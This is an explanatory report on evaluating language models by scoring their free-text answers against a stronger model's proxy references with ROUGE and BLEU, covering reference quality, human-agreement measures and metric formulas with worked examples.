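# Scoring free-text answers against a stronger model's answers: proxy references, overlap metrics and what they show about task understanding

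## Scoring free text when no human answers exist

Evaluators often score a language model by comparing its answers with answers they already trust, but for many everyday tasks nobody has written such answers. Suppose a team wants to compare four models on 1,000 open-ended instructions, such as "Explain to a new tenant how to bleed a radiator" or "Write a polite refusal to a wedding invitation". The team has no human answers and no budget to commission them, so it sends the instructions to a stronger model, usually a commercial one, and stores the replies. These replies are *proxy references*, and the stronger model is the *reference model*. Each of the four *candidate models* then answers the same instructions. A script compares each answer with its proxy reference using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed.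 If one candidate averages 0.31 and another 0.24, the team ranks the first higher and may report that it understood the instructions better.

Several papers have used ROUGE-L to score free text against a stronger model's answers. *MiniLLM* (2023), which introduced a way of training small models, reports ROUGE-L on VicunaEval, a set of 80 questions whose "ground truth" answers were written by ChatGPT, according to a footnote. *Role-playing Prompt Framework* (2024) used GPT-4o as the reference model and treats higher ROUGE-L as evidence, "to some extent", of better performance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported the metric on VicunaEval as recently as May 2026, in *EGAD*, alongside grades from GPT-4. *DistillLens* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Yizhong Wang and colleagues to defend ROUGE-L as a suitable proxy. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*,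 Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) read that result more narrowly, as support for using ROUGE-L on classification tasks with short outputs. On that reading, the result doesn't support using it to score longer free text, such as an 80-word explanation of a radiator valve.

The candidate models in these comparisons have usually been trained by instruction tuning, distillation or both. *Instruction tuning* trains a model further on thousands of instructions paired with answers, such as "Translate 'good morning' into French" with "Bonjour", which makes it more likely to produce answers like those. *Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student trains on the text of the teacher's answers, such as its answer to the French question. In another version, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities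 for each next word, say 80% for "Bonjour" and 15% for "Salut". A student can pick up its teacher's phrasing along with its answers, and overlap scores count shared phrasing.

### Many right answers, and four ways to score them

Free-text answers can't be checked against a key the way multiple-choice answers can. In a word-analogy example from *Instructive Decoding* (2023), the fixed reference was "knife" and a model answered "spatula", which was valid in context. An overlap metric scores this answer zero because it shares no word with the reference.

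Longer answers leave far more room to differ. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.7 Sol, independently answer 1,853 questions about classic books. A third model graded the answers blind, and both sets averaged 91.4 points out of 100, but ROUGE-L between the two sets was only 0.20. The researchers' own question-answering system answered 1,119 of the questions and scored 0.16 against the references, although a judge model found 83% of its answers consistent with them. So on this task, good answers from a frontier model scored only 0.04 higher than answers from a much cheaper system. Scores were low partly because the two models' answers differed in length, averaging 31 words for one and 51 for the other. A score of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean "16% right", though the metric may still rank models correctly, because small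 differences can be informative when averaged over 1,000 instructions.

The team in the opening case has four options.

*Human rating.* People read the candidates' answers and mark them. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard, but add that it is expensive and can't be exactly reproduced. Three raters who each spend three minutes on each of the team's 4,000 answers would need 600 hours in total. Expert rating is much more expensive. In *GDPval*, which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that a single comparison took a specialist over an hour. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers of 2018 to 2024 and found human ratings, alone or alongside other measures,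 in only 13%.

For human-written references, people write one good answer per instruction, and evaluators reuse it for every model they test later. But one reference, or even a few, can't cover all the acceptable answers to an open-ended instruction. Evaluators can also use human references without measuring word overlap. The HREF evaluation in *Tulu 3* (2024) gives them to a judge model, a language model prompted to grade answers, but only for the seven of its eleven kinds of task where they helped.

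Proxy references are answers written by a stronger model. They are cheap and quick to produce, but they still have the coverage problem. They also add a new problem, because nobody knows which of the 1,000 references are wrong unless somebody reads them.

A judge model can also mark an answer without a reference, using only the instruction and the answer. This removes the penalty for saying "spatula", but the judge must work out what a right answer would be. GPT-4 was not good at this in 2024. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that when human raters had given an answer the lowest mark, GPT-4 agreed with them 88% of the time with a human reference in its prompt and 65% without one. Current judges are much stronger, so the size of that gap is out of date.

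### From overlap to understanding

To get from an overlap score to a claim about understanding, an evaluator has to accept four statements:

1. The candidate's answer resembles the proxy reference.
2. The proxy reference is right.
3. So the candidate's answer is right.
4. So the candidate understood the task.

Every benchmark depends on a chain like this. Bean and colleagues describe how researchers turn an abstract phenomenon into a task, score the task with a metric, and make a claim about the phenomenon. They use *construct validity* to mean how well the score supports the claim.

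Resemblance to a stronger model's answer is informative only if the score reflects the parts of the text that make an answer right. "The treaty was signed in 1648" and "The treaty was signed in 1684" share five of their six words but differ in the date, which is the answer. Shared openings and stock phrases also raise a score without making an answer right.

Someone should check that the references are right, at least on a sample. A stronger model is right more often than a weaker one on average, but any individual reference could still be wrong. For open-ended instructions, even a right reference is only one of the acceptable answers.

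If the reference is right, a nearly identical candidate is probably right too. If the two texts overlap only a little, the score is weak evidence either way, because the candidate could be a bad answer or a good one in other words. Real scores are mostly low. On VicunaEval, every model that Zhang and colleagues tested, teachers included, scored between 15.4 and 21.5 on a 100-point scale, far from the scores near 100 where the inference would be safest. In one of their comparisons, a student model outscored its own teacher, which was twice its size, by 17.9 to 16.7, while GPT-4's grades put the two about level (46.8 and 47.1). Across many instructions, better models may still come closer to the references than worse ones, but whether they do has to be tested and seems to depend heavily on the task.

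An evaluator can infer understanding from a right answer only after ruling out other ways the model could have produced it. The model may have guessed from a short list of labels or repeated something from its training data.

### What understanding a task means here

In this report, *task understanding* means producing the right output because of what the instruction asks, so that the output changes correctly when the instruction does. For example, if a model is given the review "The film was dull" and the instruction "Answer yes if the review is positive", it should answer "no". If the instruction changes to "Answer yes if the review is negative", a model that understands the task switches to "yes", while a model that only associates gloomy reviews with "no" still answers "no", which is now wrong. This definition covers only the model's behaviour and makes no claim about its internal workings.

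*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested whether small models of the time used the content of task definitions. It trained one copy of a model with full definitions and another with definitions that kept only the permitted labels for classification tasks and nothing for writing tasks. The two copies scored almost the same on unseen tasks, so their good scores owed little to the content of the definitions. Kung and Peng also removed this content at test time from the definitions given to Alpaca, a model trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Alpaca's ROUGE-L on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, which suggests that it had been using the definitions.

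*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) applies the approach to the problem instead of the instruction, with small edits to logic puzzles that change the correct answer. On FOLIO, a set of premises and hypotheses, accuracy consistently fell after these edits, and it fell sharply for some high-performing models.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with understanding. *Correctness* is a property of a single answer, and even a lucky guess can be correct. *Fluency* means that the text reads naturally. In the tests by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, human raters scored every model at 98 or 99 out of 100 for naturalness and between 32 and 47 for correctness, so fluency was almost no guide to whether an answer was right. An overlap score against proxy references most directly measures *likeness to another model*. This differs from correctness, since "Spatula" was correct but unlike the reference, and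 "1684" was wrong but resembled it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a short exam can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few typical ways, and good questions catch those. If a model can go wrong in ways no person would, passing the same exam is weaker evidence that it understands. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as a type of rhyme scheme, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. These models were of the GPT-4o generation and newer ones may do far better, but the argument doesn't depend on the failure rate. It implies that evaluators should test a concept in several ways before they conclude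 that a model understands it, which one overlap score per instruction cannot do.

### Human judgement as the yardstick

To test whether an automatic score can be trusted, researchers collect human ratings for a sample of answers and check whether the score ranks those answers in the same order. Two measures of agreement are common.

*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree by comparing the order of each pair of items. Suppose human raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and ROUGE-L ranks them A, C, B. Of the three pairs, the rankings agree on A over B and A over C, and disagree on B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

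Tau handles ties poorly, and human ratings contain many of them. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had raters mark answers from 1 to 3, and on average 56% of pairs tied. On one task every answer got the lowest mark, which leaves tau with no order to compare. They therefore used *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs that a metric orders, or ties, as the human raters do. Since ROUGE-L rarely gives two long answers exactly the same score, they treated scores less than 0.061 apart as a tie. If the raters give A and B a 3 and C a 1, and ROUGE-L gives them 0.42, 0.38 and 0.18, then A and B count as tied, C comes last, and pairwise accuracy is 3 out of 3. Tau in its simplest form would be 2/3, because it gives no credit for the tie. Doostmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise accuracy ignores how high the scores are, so a metric that marks every answer 3 gets a perfect score even if the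 raters marked every answer 1.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard because raters disagree. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students placed 100 model responses on a five-point scale from rejection to endorsement. They gave the same mark 56% of the time and were within a point of each other 95% of the time. A judge model, GPT-4.1, matched one student on 80% of responses and the other on 62%, so how good it looked depended a good deal on which student it was compared with. The professionals in GDPval agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. Raters sometimes agree much more closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters of 300 responses reached an average correlation of 0.967. The kind of task seems to matter most. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports the highest agreement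 on an image task with a clear target and lower agreement on two open-ended tasks, one of which asked raters how funny an acronym was.

That paper calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for an automated scorer. The idea is sensible, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. Researchers usually merge the human ratings into one label, by majority or median, and score the machine against that. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that merging smooths away individual quirks, so the merged label is easier to match than the ratings of other individuals, which are what each human is compared with. The paper instead holds out each human in turn and scores that person against the median of the rest. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judge models from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall.

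Looking only at the disputed items introduces a different error. If researchers select the answers on which a panel disagreed, the panel's members will by construction agree poorly on them, so any outsider can look better than they do. He et al. tested this on code summaries by replacing the machine with a held-out human, who showed the same apparent advantage.

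## How a stronger model's answers are made into references

Model-written answers first became common as training data. Around 2022, researchers wanted far more pairs of instructions and answers than they could pay people to write, so they had language models write them. Some of those answers later ended up in test sets.

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) built one of the early large collections in *Unnatural Instructions*. They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 three example tasks, had it write a fourth, and repeated this until they had 68,478 tasks. People contributed 15 example tasks, about an hour's work. Each new task had an instruction, an input such as a film review, and sometimes a constraint on the answer, such as "True" or "False" only. The same model then answered every task. Honovich and colleagues intended these answers as references "for training and/or evaluation".

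They also read 200 of the tasks. Of these, 113 were entirely correct, nine had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that didn't fit the instruction, and 43 had a wrong answer. So the model got 28% of the 156 tasks that made sense wrong. These errors did little harm in training, since models trained on the data rivalled models trained on human-made sets. They do more harm in a test, because a candidate can lose points for a correct answer when the reference is wrong.

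Researchers still used the collection as a test. *MiniLLM* sampled 10,000 of its tasks in 2023 as one of five test sets, and later papers on distillation did the same. Zhang and colleagues did so in May 2026, and *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) followed in August, with ROUGE-L as its primary metric. The models in these tests are now much newer than the references. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), one of the teachers is Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model that almost certainly answers the tasks better than the reference model, text-davinci-002. A candidate can lose points by answering correctly where the reference is wrong.

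Other evaluators have language models build new test sets. *EmbGen* (2026) reports BLEU and ROUGE on such sets. It also reports grades from GPT-5, which was not the model that built the sets, to avoid bias.

One benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) compares a judge model's ratings of 54 code directories, on a scale from 1 to 5, with reference ratings. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 of theirs on average, and used it to rate the other 39. These references are numbers rather than texts, but a model has replaced a human in the same way. Wahi explains that the alternative was no benchmark at all, and admits that the paper argues against this same arrangement.

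The 0.3 figure may overstate the model's performance, because it comes from the directories on which Wahi tuned the model. In a related test, a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories exactly matched human ratings 80% of the time on those directories, but matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time on all 54. The judge may have done worse on the new directories, or some of the 39 model-made ratings may be wrong. It would take more human ratings to tell which.

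### The choices that shape a reference

The team with 1,000 instructions and no human answers has to make several choices before it has usable references, and most of these choices can affect the later scores.

The first step is to choose the reference model and record its exact version. A different model writes answers of different length and wording, which changes every candidate's overlap score. The scores may not change equally, and models related to the reference model may gain. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) requested answers from "gpt-4", a name with no date or version number. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of five recent models, and gives each model's full identifier and the period in which it was used.

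Liu and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters on 120 documents. Raters compared human summaries with model summaries written under different conditions. They judged how much of the important content each summary covered (informativeness), whether it was true to the source (faithfulness), and how coherent and concise it was. The table gives the share of comparisons that the human summary won, so a lower number means better model summaries. *Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word.

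| How the models wrote | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, temperature 0 | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| One-sentence prompt, temperature 0 | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed prompt, temperature 0.3 | 70% | 69% | 45% | 51% |
| Detailed prompt, temperature 0.7 | 70% | 69% | 42% | 48% |
| List the main claims first, then write | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
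| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

The detailed prompt did better than the one-sentence prompt on every measure, and listing the claims first improved the content but made the answers somewhat less concise. With 120 documents, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The prompt probably affects an overlap score more by changing the answer's form than by changing its quality.

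Peng and colleagues ran into this problem of form when they had GPT-4 answer tasks from the *Unnatural Instructions* collection. They used ROUGE-L to score about 9,000 answers against the existing ones from text-davinci-002. On average, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca, a far smaller model, and it scored higher only where the reference was more than about four words long. When the reference was short, GPT-4 usually gave the right answer but added extra words, which Peng and colleagues think lowered its score. For example, if the reference is "True" and a candidate writes "The statement is true", only one of the candidate's four words matches. Its balanced ROUGE-L score (F1) is 0.4, whereas "True" alone would score 1.

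The way Honovich and colleagues made the references may have added to the problem. They gave text-davinci-002 the constraint on the answer while it was writing, then discarded the constraint. Unless the instruction repeats it, nothing in a candidate's prompt indicates that the reference is a bare "True". A team making new references can avoid this by giving the candidates the exact prompt it gave the reference model. It should also check the length limit. Peng and colleagues capped GPT-4 at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reference that hits such a cap stops mid-sentence, so a candidate that finishes the answer gets no credit for the rest.

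Papers differ in the temperature they use to generate references. Honovich and colleagues generated tasks at a high temperature for variety, and answers with no randomness for accuracy. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and took a single answer per instruction. Temperature made almost no difference to quality in the table above, but it does affect which of several equally good wordings becomes the reference. Suppose that swapping a reference for another draw from the same model typically moves a candidate's score on that instruction by 0.05, up or down. The effect on the average would be about 0.002 over 1,000 instructions, but about 0.006 over the 80 questions of VicunaEval, which is roughly the gap between two of the training methods that *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* compares on that set. The paper's error ranges come from running each candidate five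 times against the same references, so they don't include variation from the choice of reference.

The team can also ask for several answers per instruction. It could keep them all and give a candidate credit for matching any of them, which would help with cases like "spatula" and "knife", or it could keep only the best. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) keep only the best in *Integrated Framework for LLM Evaluation with Answer Generation*. Their reference model answers each question three times (normally, in the role of an expert and step by step) and picks the best answer. Two specialist models then check that answer for false claims and toxic language, and the reference model revises it.

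Lee and colleagues tested the revision with four small models on three sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, once by 24.8 percentage points. In the other, Qwen2.5-7B on the exam questions of MMLU, it fell from 30.0% to 25.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had little room to improve, which seems unlikely given that it started at 30%. Even after revision, none of the four models got much more than a quarter of the MMLU questions right, so revision doesn't make up for a weak reference model.

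The team then has to remove failed answers. Honovich and colleagues dropped empty answers and did little other filtering. An empty reference is fairly harmless, since every candidate scores zero on it. An error message saved as an answer is worse, because candidates gain points for chance overlap with it. Wahi describes a silent failure of this kind, in which a program that couldn't read a judge model's replies replaced every missing rating with a 3. Because 3 is close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected a broken prompt as its best one.

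Finally, the team stores the texts, ideally with the prompt, model identifier, settings and date. Later users need the texts themselves because repeating the process may produce different ones. They also need to know whether a person or a model wrote them. *DistillLens* describes ROUGE-L as a comparison with "ground truth references" across all its test sets, including the one that text-davinci-002 answered. A reader who doesn't know where those answers came from would assume that people had written or at least checked them.

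### How good the references are

The 28% error rate for text-davinci-002 dates from 2022. By early 2024, GPT-4 did much better in a small study. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write reference answers to 100 questions on reasoning, entailment, question answering and summarization, along with reference critiques of other models' answers. They call this output "a proxy of the references". Two postgraduate students, who could look things up online, rated its quality from 1 to 7. The answers averaged 6.51 and the critiques 6.56.

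These marks are high, but the average could still include a good number of bad references. If every good answer got a 7 and every bad one a 1, an average of 6.51 would mean 8% were bad, or 12% if the bad ones got a 3. The share of wrong answers would be more useful to an evaluator, and Honovich and colleagues reported it, but Sun and colleagues did not. Most of the questions also came from sets with fairly definite answers, so the result is weaker evidence about open-ended writing.

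Researchers have studied summaries more, but the evidence conflicts. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models matched or outperformed human writers. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred model summaries to human-written ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues (2024) had professional freelancers write new reference summaries of news articles, and raters judged the models' summaries broadly comparable to the freelancers'.

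Liu and colleagues found the opposite in June 2026 with much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5). They used 1,820 items from five datasets of Chinese web novels, science papers, news stories told by several outlets, academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each item, three raters saw one human summary and five model summaries, unlabelled and in random order. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on the four qualities in the table above, then ranked all six. Raters had to pass a test against expert ratings to take part, and only 167 of 787 applicants did.

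People ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. When the five models judged the summaries, with none scoring its own, they preferred the human ones by slightly larger margins than people did.

Liu and colleagues think the earlier studies came out differently because raters who give only one overall verdict are swayed by fluent prose. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also gave an overall ranking and still put the human summaries first, though scoring the content beforehand may have made them weigh it more heavily. The material probably matters too. On the science papers, the judge models scored human writers 0.18 points higher on informativeness for the shortest third of documents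 and 0.54 points higher for the longest third. News articles are usually short, so a near tie there is compatible with a clear human lead on long documents. The quality of the human references also varies between datasets, and some of those in the 2026 study came from domain experts.

The result also depends on how "faithful" is defined. Liu and colleagues checked the summaries with four automatic fact-checking methods. When the evidence included web sources, human summaries scored higher on average than the models' summaries. With only the source document as evidence, the human summaries of science papers fell to 0.69, below all five models, which scored between 0.72 and 0.75. The human writers had added background for lay readers that was true but not in the paper.

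Proxy references for long documents are likely to leave out important points. A candidate summary that includes such a point gains nothing for it and may lose some precision. Liu and colleagues also found that all five models used a less varied vocabulary than people and followed the order of the source more closely. A candidate summary written the same way will tend to overlap more with such a reference, whether or not it is better.

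### Problems particular to proprietary models

Most reference models are commercial systems that the evaluator doesn't control, and the provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it. If an evaluator makes 600 references in March and the other 400 in June, two different models may have written them, producing answers that differ in length and format. Candidates would then score differently on the two parts for reasons unrelated to the instructions. A dated version name reduces this risk. Liu and colleagues used their five models over eleven weeks, and only one of the identifiers they list, GPT-5.4-2026-03-05, contains a date. The other models may have stayed the same throughout, but a reader can't tell from their names.

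Providers also retire models. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 in January 2024, so nobody can extend the *Unnatural Instructions* references with the model that generated them, or check how much its answers vary between runs. The existing references can still be used to test other models. Evaluators who expect to add instructions later are safer with a model whose weights they can download and keep.

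Refusals can badly distort a comparison. Suppose the reference model declines 30 of the 1,000 instructions with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A candidate that declines the same 30 in nearly the same words might average 0.90 on them, while one that gives good answers gets 0.05. Over the whole test, this gives the refusing candidate an advantage of about 0.026, more than a third of the 0.07 gap between the two candidates in the opening example. Deleting the 30 instructions removes the distortion but also the borderline requests, on which candidates may differ most. Having a person write those 30 answers is better and takes little work. Some refusals are the right answer, so somebody has to read them before deciding which to replace. Refusal policies also change between model versions, so a new set of references can contain different refusals even with the same prompt and settings.

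Legal terms can also limit how a stronger model's answers are used. The release page for *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* restricts its GPT-4 answers to non-commercial research and makes their use subject to OpenAI's terms. A company needs to check such terms before publishing a benchmark or training on the same answers.

The secret training data is the hardest problem to deal with. If the reference model saw an instruction and a published answer to it during training, its reference may partly repeat that answer, and a candidate trained on the same web page will match it without having worked anything out. Outsiders can't search the data to check. Liu and colleagues had a related worry, that their models had already seen the published human summaries. They had 81 people write 120 new ones without AI tools, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five datasets. On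 science papers, for example, the lead on informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure had been hiding part of the gap. But the new writers also worked from the same detailed prompt as the models, which the original writers never saw, so a better fit to the task could explain the change just as well.

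## What ROUGE and BLEU count

Once a team has stored its references, a script scores each answer against its reference, usually with a metric older than instruction-following models. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations, and Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries. Both compare a machine's text with one that a person wrote from the same source. The source fixes most of the content in those tasks, so two good translations usually share a fair amount of wording. An instruction such as "Write a polite refusal to a wedding invitation" fixes much less. ROUGE spread to such tasks anyway, and it still dominates summarization. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of recent summarization papers.

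### The formulas

Both metrics count *n-grams*, which are runs of n neighbouring words. "Bleeding" is a 1-gram and "risk of" is a 2-gram. The formulas use three counts:

- rₙ is the number of n-grams in the reference.
- cₙ is the number of n-grams in the candidate's answer.
- mₙ is the number of matches between them. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an answer of "the the the" gets one match from a reference with a single "the".

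ROUGE-N comes in three versions:

recall = mₙ / rₙ

precision = mₙ / cₙ

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2mₙ / (rₙ + cₙ)

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer that appears in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is close to the lower of the two when they are far apart.

ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches with ℓ, the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has r words and the answer has c, recall is ℓ / r, precision is ℓ / c, and F1 is 2ℓ / (r + c).

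BLEU uses only precision, for n-grams of one to four words:

pₙ = mₙ / cₙ

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a candidate consisting of four consecutive words from a ten-word reference would get a perfect score, since its precision would be 1 for every n-gram length. The penalty cuts that score to e^(1 − 10/4), or 0.22.

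Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets. It adds up the matches and the n-grams across all the answers before dividing, so a precision of zero is rare. Zero precisions are common when scoring a single short answer, and just one makes the whole score zero. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU on single answers as a training reward and applies smoothing to avoid these zeros.

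### A wrong answer that scores 0.80

Suppose the question is "Is it safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin?" Warfarin prevents blood clots. The reference answer is "No, taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." One candidate answers "Yes, taking ibuprofen with warfarin lowers the risk of bleeding", which is wrong and dangerous. Another answers "Avoid it: the two drugs together make serious bleeds more likely", which is right.

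The script lowercases the text and removes punctuation. The reference and the wrong answer have ten words each and share eight of them: "taking", "ibuprofen", "with", "warfarin", "the", "risk", "of" and "bleeding". Recall and precision are both 8/10, so ROUGE-1 is 0.80. Each text has nine 2-grams, of which six match: "taking ibuprofen", "ibuprofen with", "with warfarin", "the risk", "risk of" and "of bleeding". ROUGE-2 is therefore 6/9, or 0.67. The eight shared words appear in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.80.

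The right answer has eleven words and shares only "the" with the ten-word reference. ROUGE-1 recall is 1/10, precision is 1/11, and F1 is 2/21, or about 0.10. They share no 2-grams, so ROUGE-2 is 0. ROUGE-L is also about 0.10, because the longest shared sequence is one word.

For BLEU, the wrong answer's four precisions are 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 2/7. The wrong answer is as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score is 0.53. The right answer gets 0 because it has no matching 2-gram. The table adds three more answers, scored the same way, with F1 for ROUGE and no smoothing for BLEU.

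| Answer | Right? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, taking ibuprofen with warfarin lowers the risk of bleeding. | No | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Avoid it: the two drugs together make serious bleeds more likely. | Yes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| No. | Yes | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| No, taking warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. | Yes | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
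| Open the valve at the side of the radiator. | No | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The radiator answer beats two of the three right answers on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, because it happens to contain "the" and "of".

### What the counts miss and what they catch

The wrong answer scores well because every word counts the same. The answer's meaning depends on "No" and "raises", but they are only two of its ten words, and changing them lowers the score exactly as much as changing "the" and "of". A wrong word also lowers the score less in a longer answer. One wrong word in an 80-word answer reduces ROUGE-1 only to 79/80, or 0.99, whichever word it is. Adding "not" to a ten-word sentence leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.95.

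Frequent words can affect a test-set average more than important ones. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) treated human photo captions as a system's output, removed one frequent word, and scored the result against other people's captions of the same photos. Removing "a" cut BLEU by 53.8%. Every metric tested penalized the loss of "a" more than the loss of "people" because "a" is so common.

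Swapped names are harder to detect because the words stay the same. "The hospital sued the insurer" and "The insurer sued the hospital" have a ROUGE-1 of 1.00. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on order, so they fall to 0.75 and 0.60. But they can also fall when reordering doesn't affect the meaning. In the table, swapping the two drug names changes nothing of substance, yet it lowers ROUGE-L to 0.80, the same as the dangerous answer's score, and puts ROUGE-2 and BLEU below that answer's scores.

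ROUGE and BLEU count a wrong number, like the "1684" in the earlier treaty example, as one wrong word, however large the error. If the reference gives a dose of 5 mg, answers of 6 mg and 5,000 mg each have one mismatched word. An answer of "five" also fails to match, although it's correct. Any paraphrase loses matches in the same way, and the warfarin answer that scored 0.10 is paraphrased throughout.

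The metrics do measure some useful things. An answer that shares "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "bleeding" with the reference is at least about the right subject, and ROUGE-2 and BLEU distinguish a sentence from the same words shuffled. When a fact has only one usual wording, an answer that matches the words will usually match the fact too. Chang and colleagues show this with a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better of two answers scored 0.18 on BLEU and the other 0.10, partly because the better one, like the reference, contained the figure 6.1 and a heading for each language. In the extreme case, where answers are one-word labels, computing an overlap score is close to checking answers against a key.

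Length strongly affects all these scores. If the reference is k times as long as the answer, ROUGE-1 F1 can't exceed 2 / (1 + k), even if every word of the answer matches. Chang and colleagues had several models write references for the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were about 1.6 times as long as the answers being tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were about 4.5 times as long. These ratios limit F1 to 0.77 with Claude's references and 0.36 with Gemini's. The brevity penalty alone multiplies BLEU by 0.55 with Claude's and 0.03 with Gemini's. Chang and colleagues suspect that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the differences between good and bad answers.

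### How settings move the score

The formulas leave several decisions open, and the warfarin example is small enough to follow each of them through.

*Stemming* reduces words to a stem before the script compares them, so "bleeds" and "bleeding" both become "bleed". The right answer then has two matches instead of one, and its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.10 to 0.19. The wrong answer stays at 0.80. Some scripts also remove *stopwords*, very common words such as "the", "of" and "with". Without stemming, this removes the right answer's only match, and its score drops to 0. The wrong answer drops to 0.71, or rises to 0.83 if the stopword list includes "yes" and "no", because the script then deletes part of the error.

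*Tokenization* splits a text into units for counting. BLEU scripts normally keep punctuation marks as separate units. Counting the comma and the full stop raises the wrong answer's BLEU from 0.53 to 0.63. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured the effect of tokenization on real translations. One system's German-to-English output scored 31.2 or 33.0 on BLEU's 100-point scale, depending on how the script split the words, and 34.2 if it also ignored capital letters. Post mainly blames the processing that researchers apply to the references, and proposes SacreBLEU, a program that processes the references itself and prints a line recording every setting.

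The original ROUGE-L program compares texts sentence by sentence, so sentence breaks also have to be marked. Without them, the program looks for a single shared sequence of words across the whole text, and an answer that makes the reference's two points in reverse order gets credit for only one of them.

Lin (2005) explains in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* that early versions of ROUGE reported only recall because the summarization contests of the time limited the length of summaries. Later versions added precision and F1 for cases with no length limit. Models answering open-ended instructions usually have no such limit, so recall rewards padding. An answer of 100 words that contains all ten words of the reference has a recall of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.18.

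A team with several references per instruction has to choose between the average score and the best one. A second reference for the warfarin question might be "Avoid the combination, because the two drugs together make bleeding more likely." The right answer scores 0.70 against it on ROUGE-1, which gives an overall score of 0.40 with averaging and 0.70 with the best match. The wrong answer still scores higher, at 0.49 and 0.80, because of its chance overlap with the first reference. Lin recommends the average for summaries, since many different summaries may be equally good, and the best match for translations and definitions, where matching one reference is enough. Open-ended instructions seem closer to the second case. BLEU pools its references, so an answer can collect matches from all of them, and adding references increases scores. In one of Post's examples, a second reference raised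 the BLEU score of the same English-to-Finnish translations from 22.04 to 25.25.

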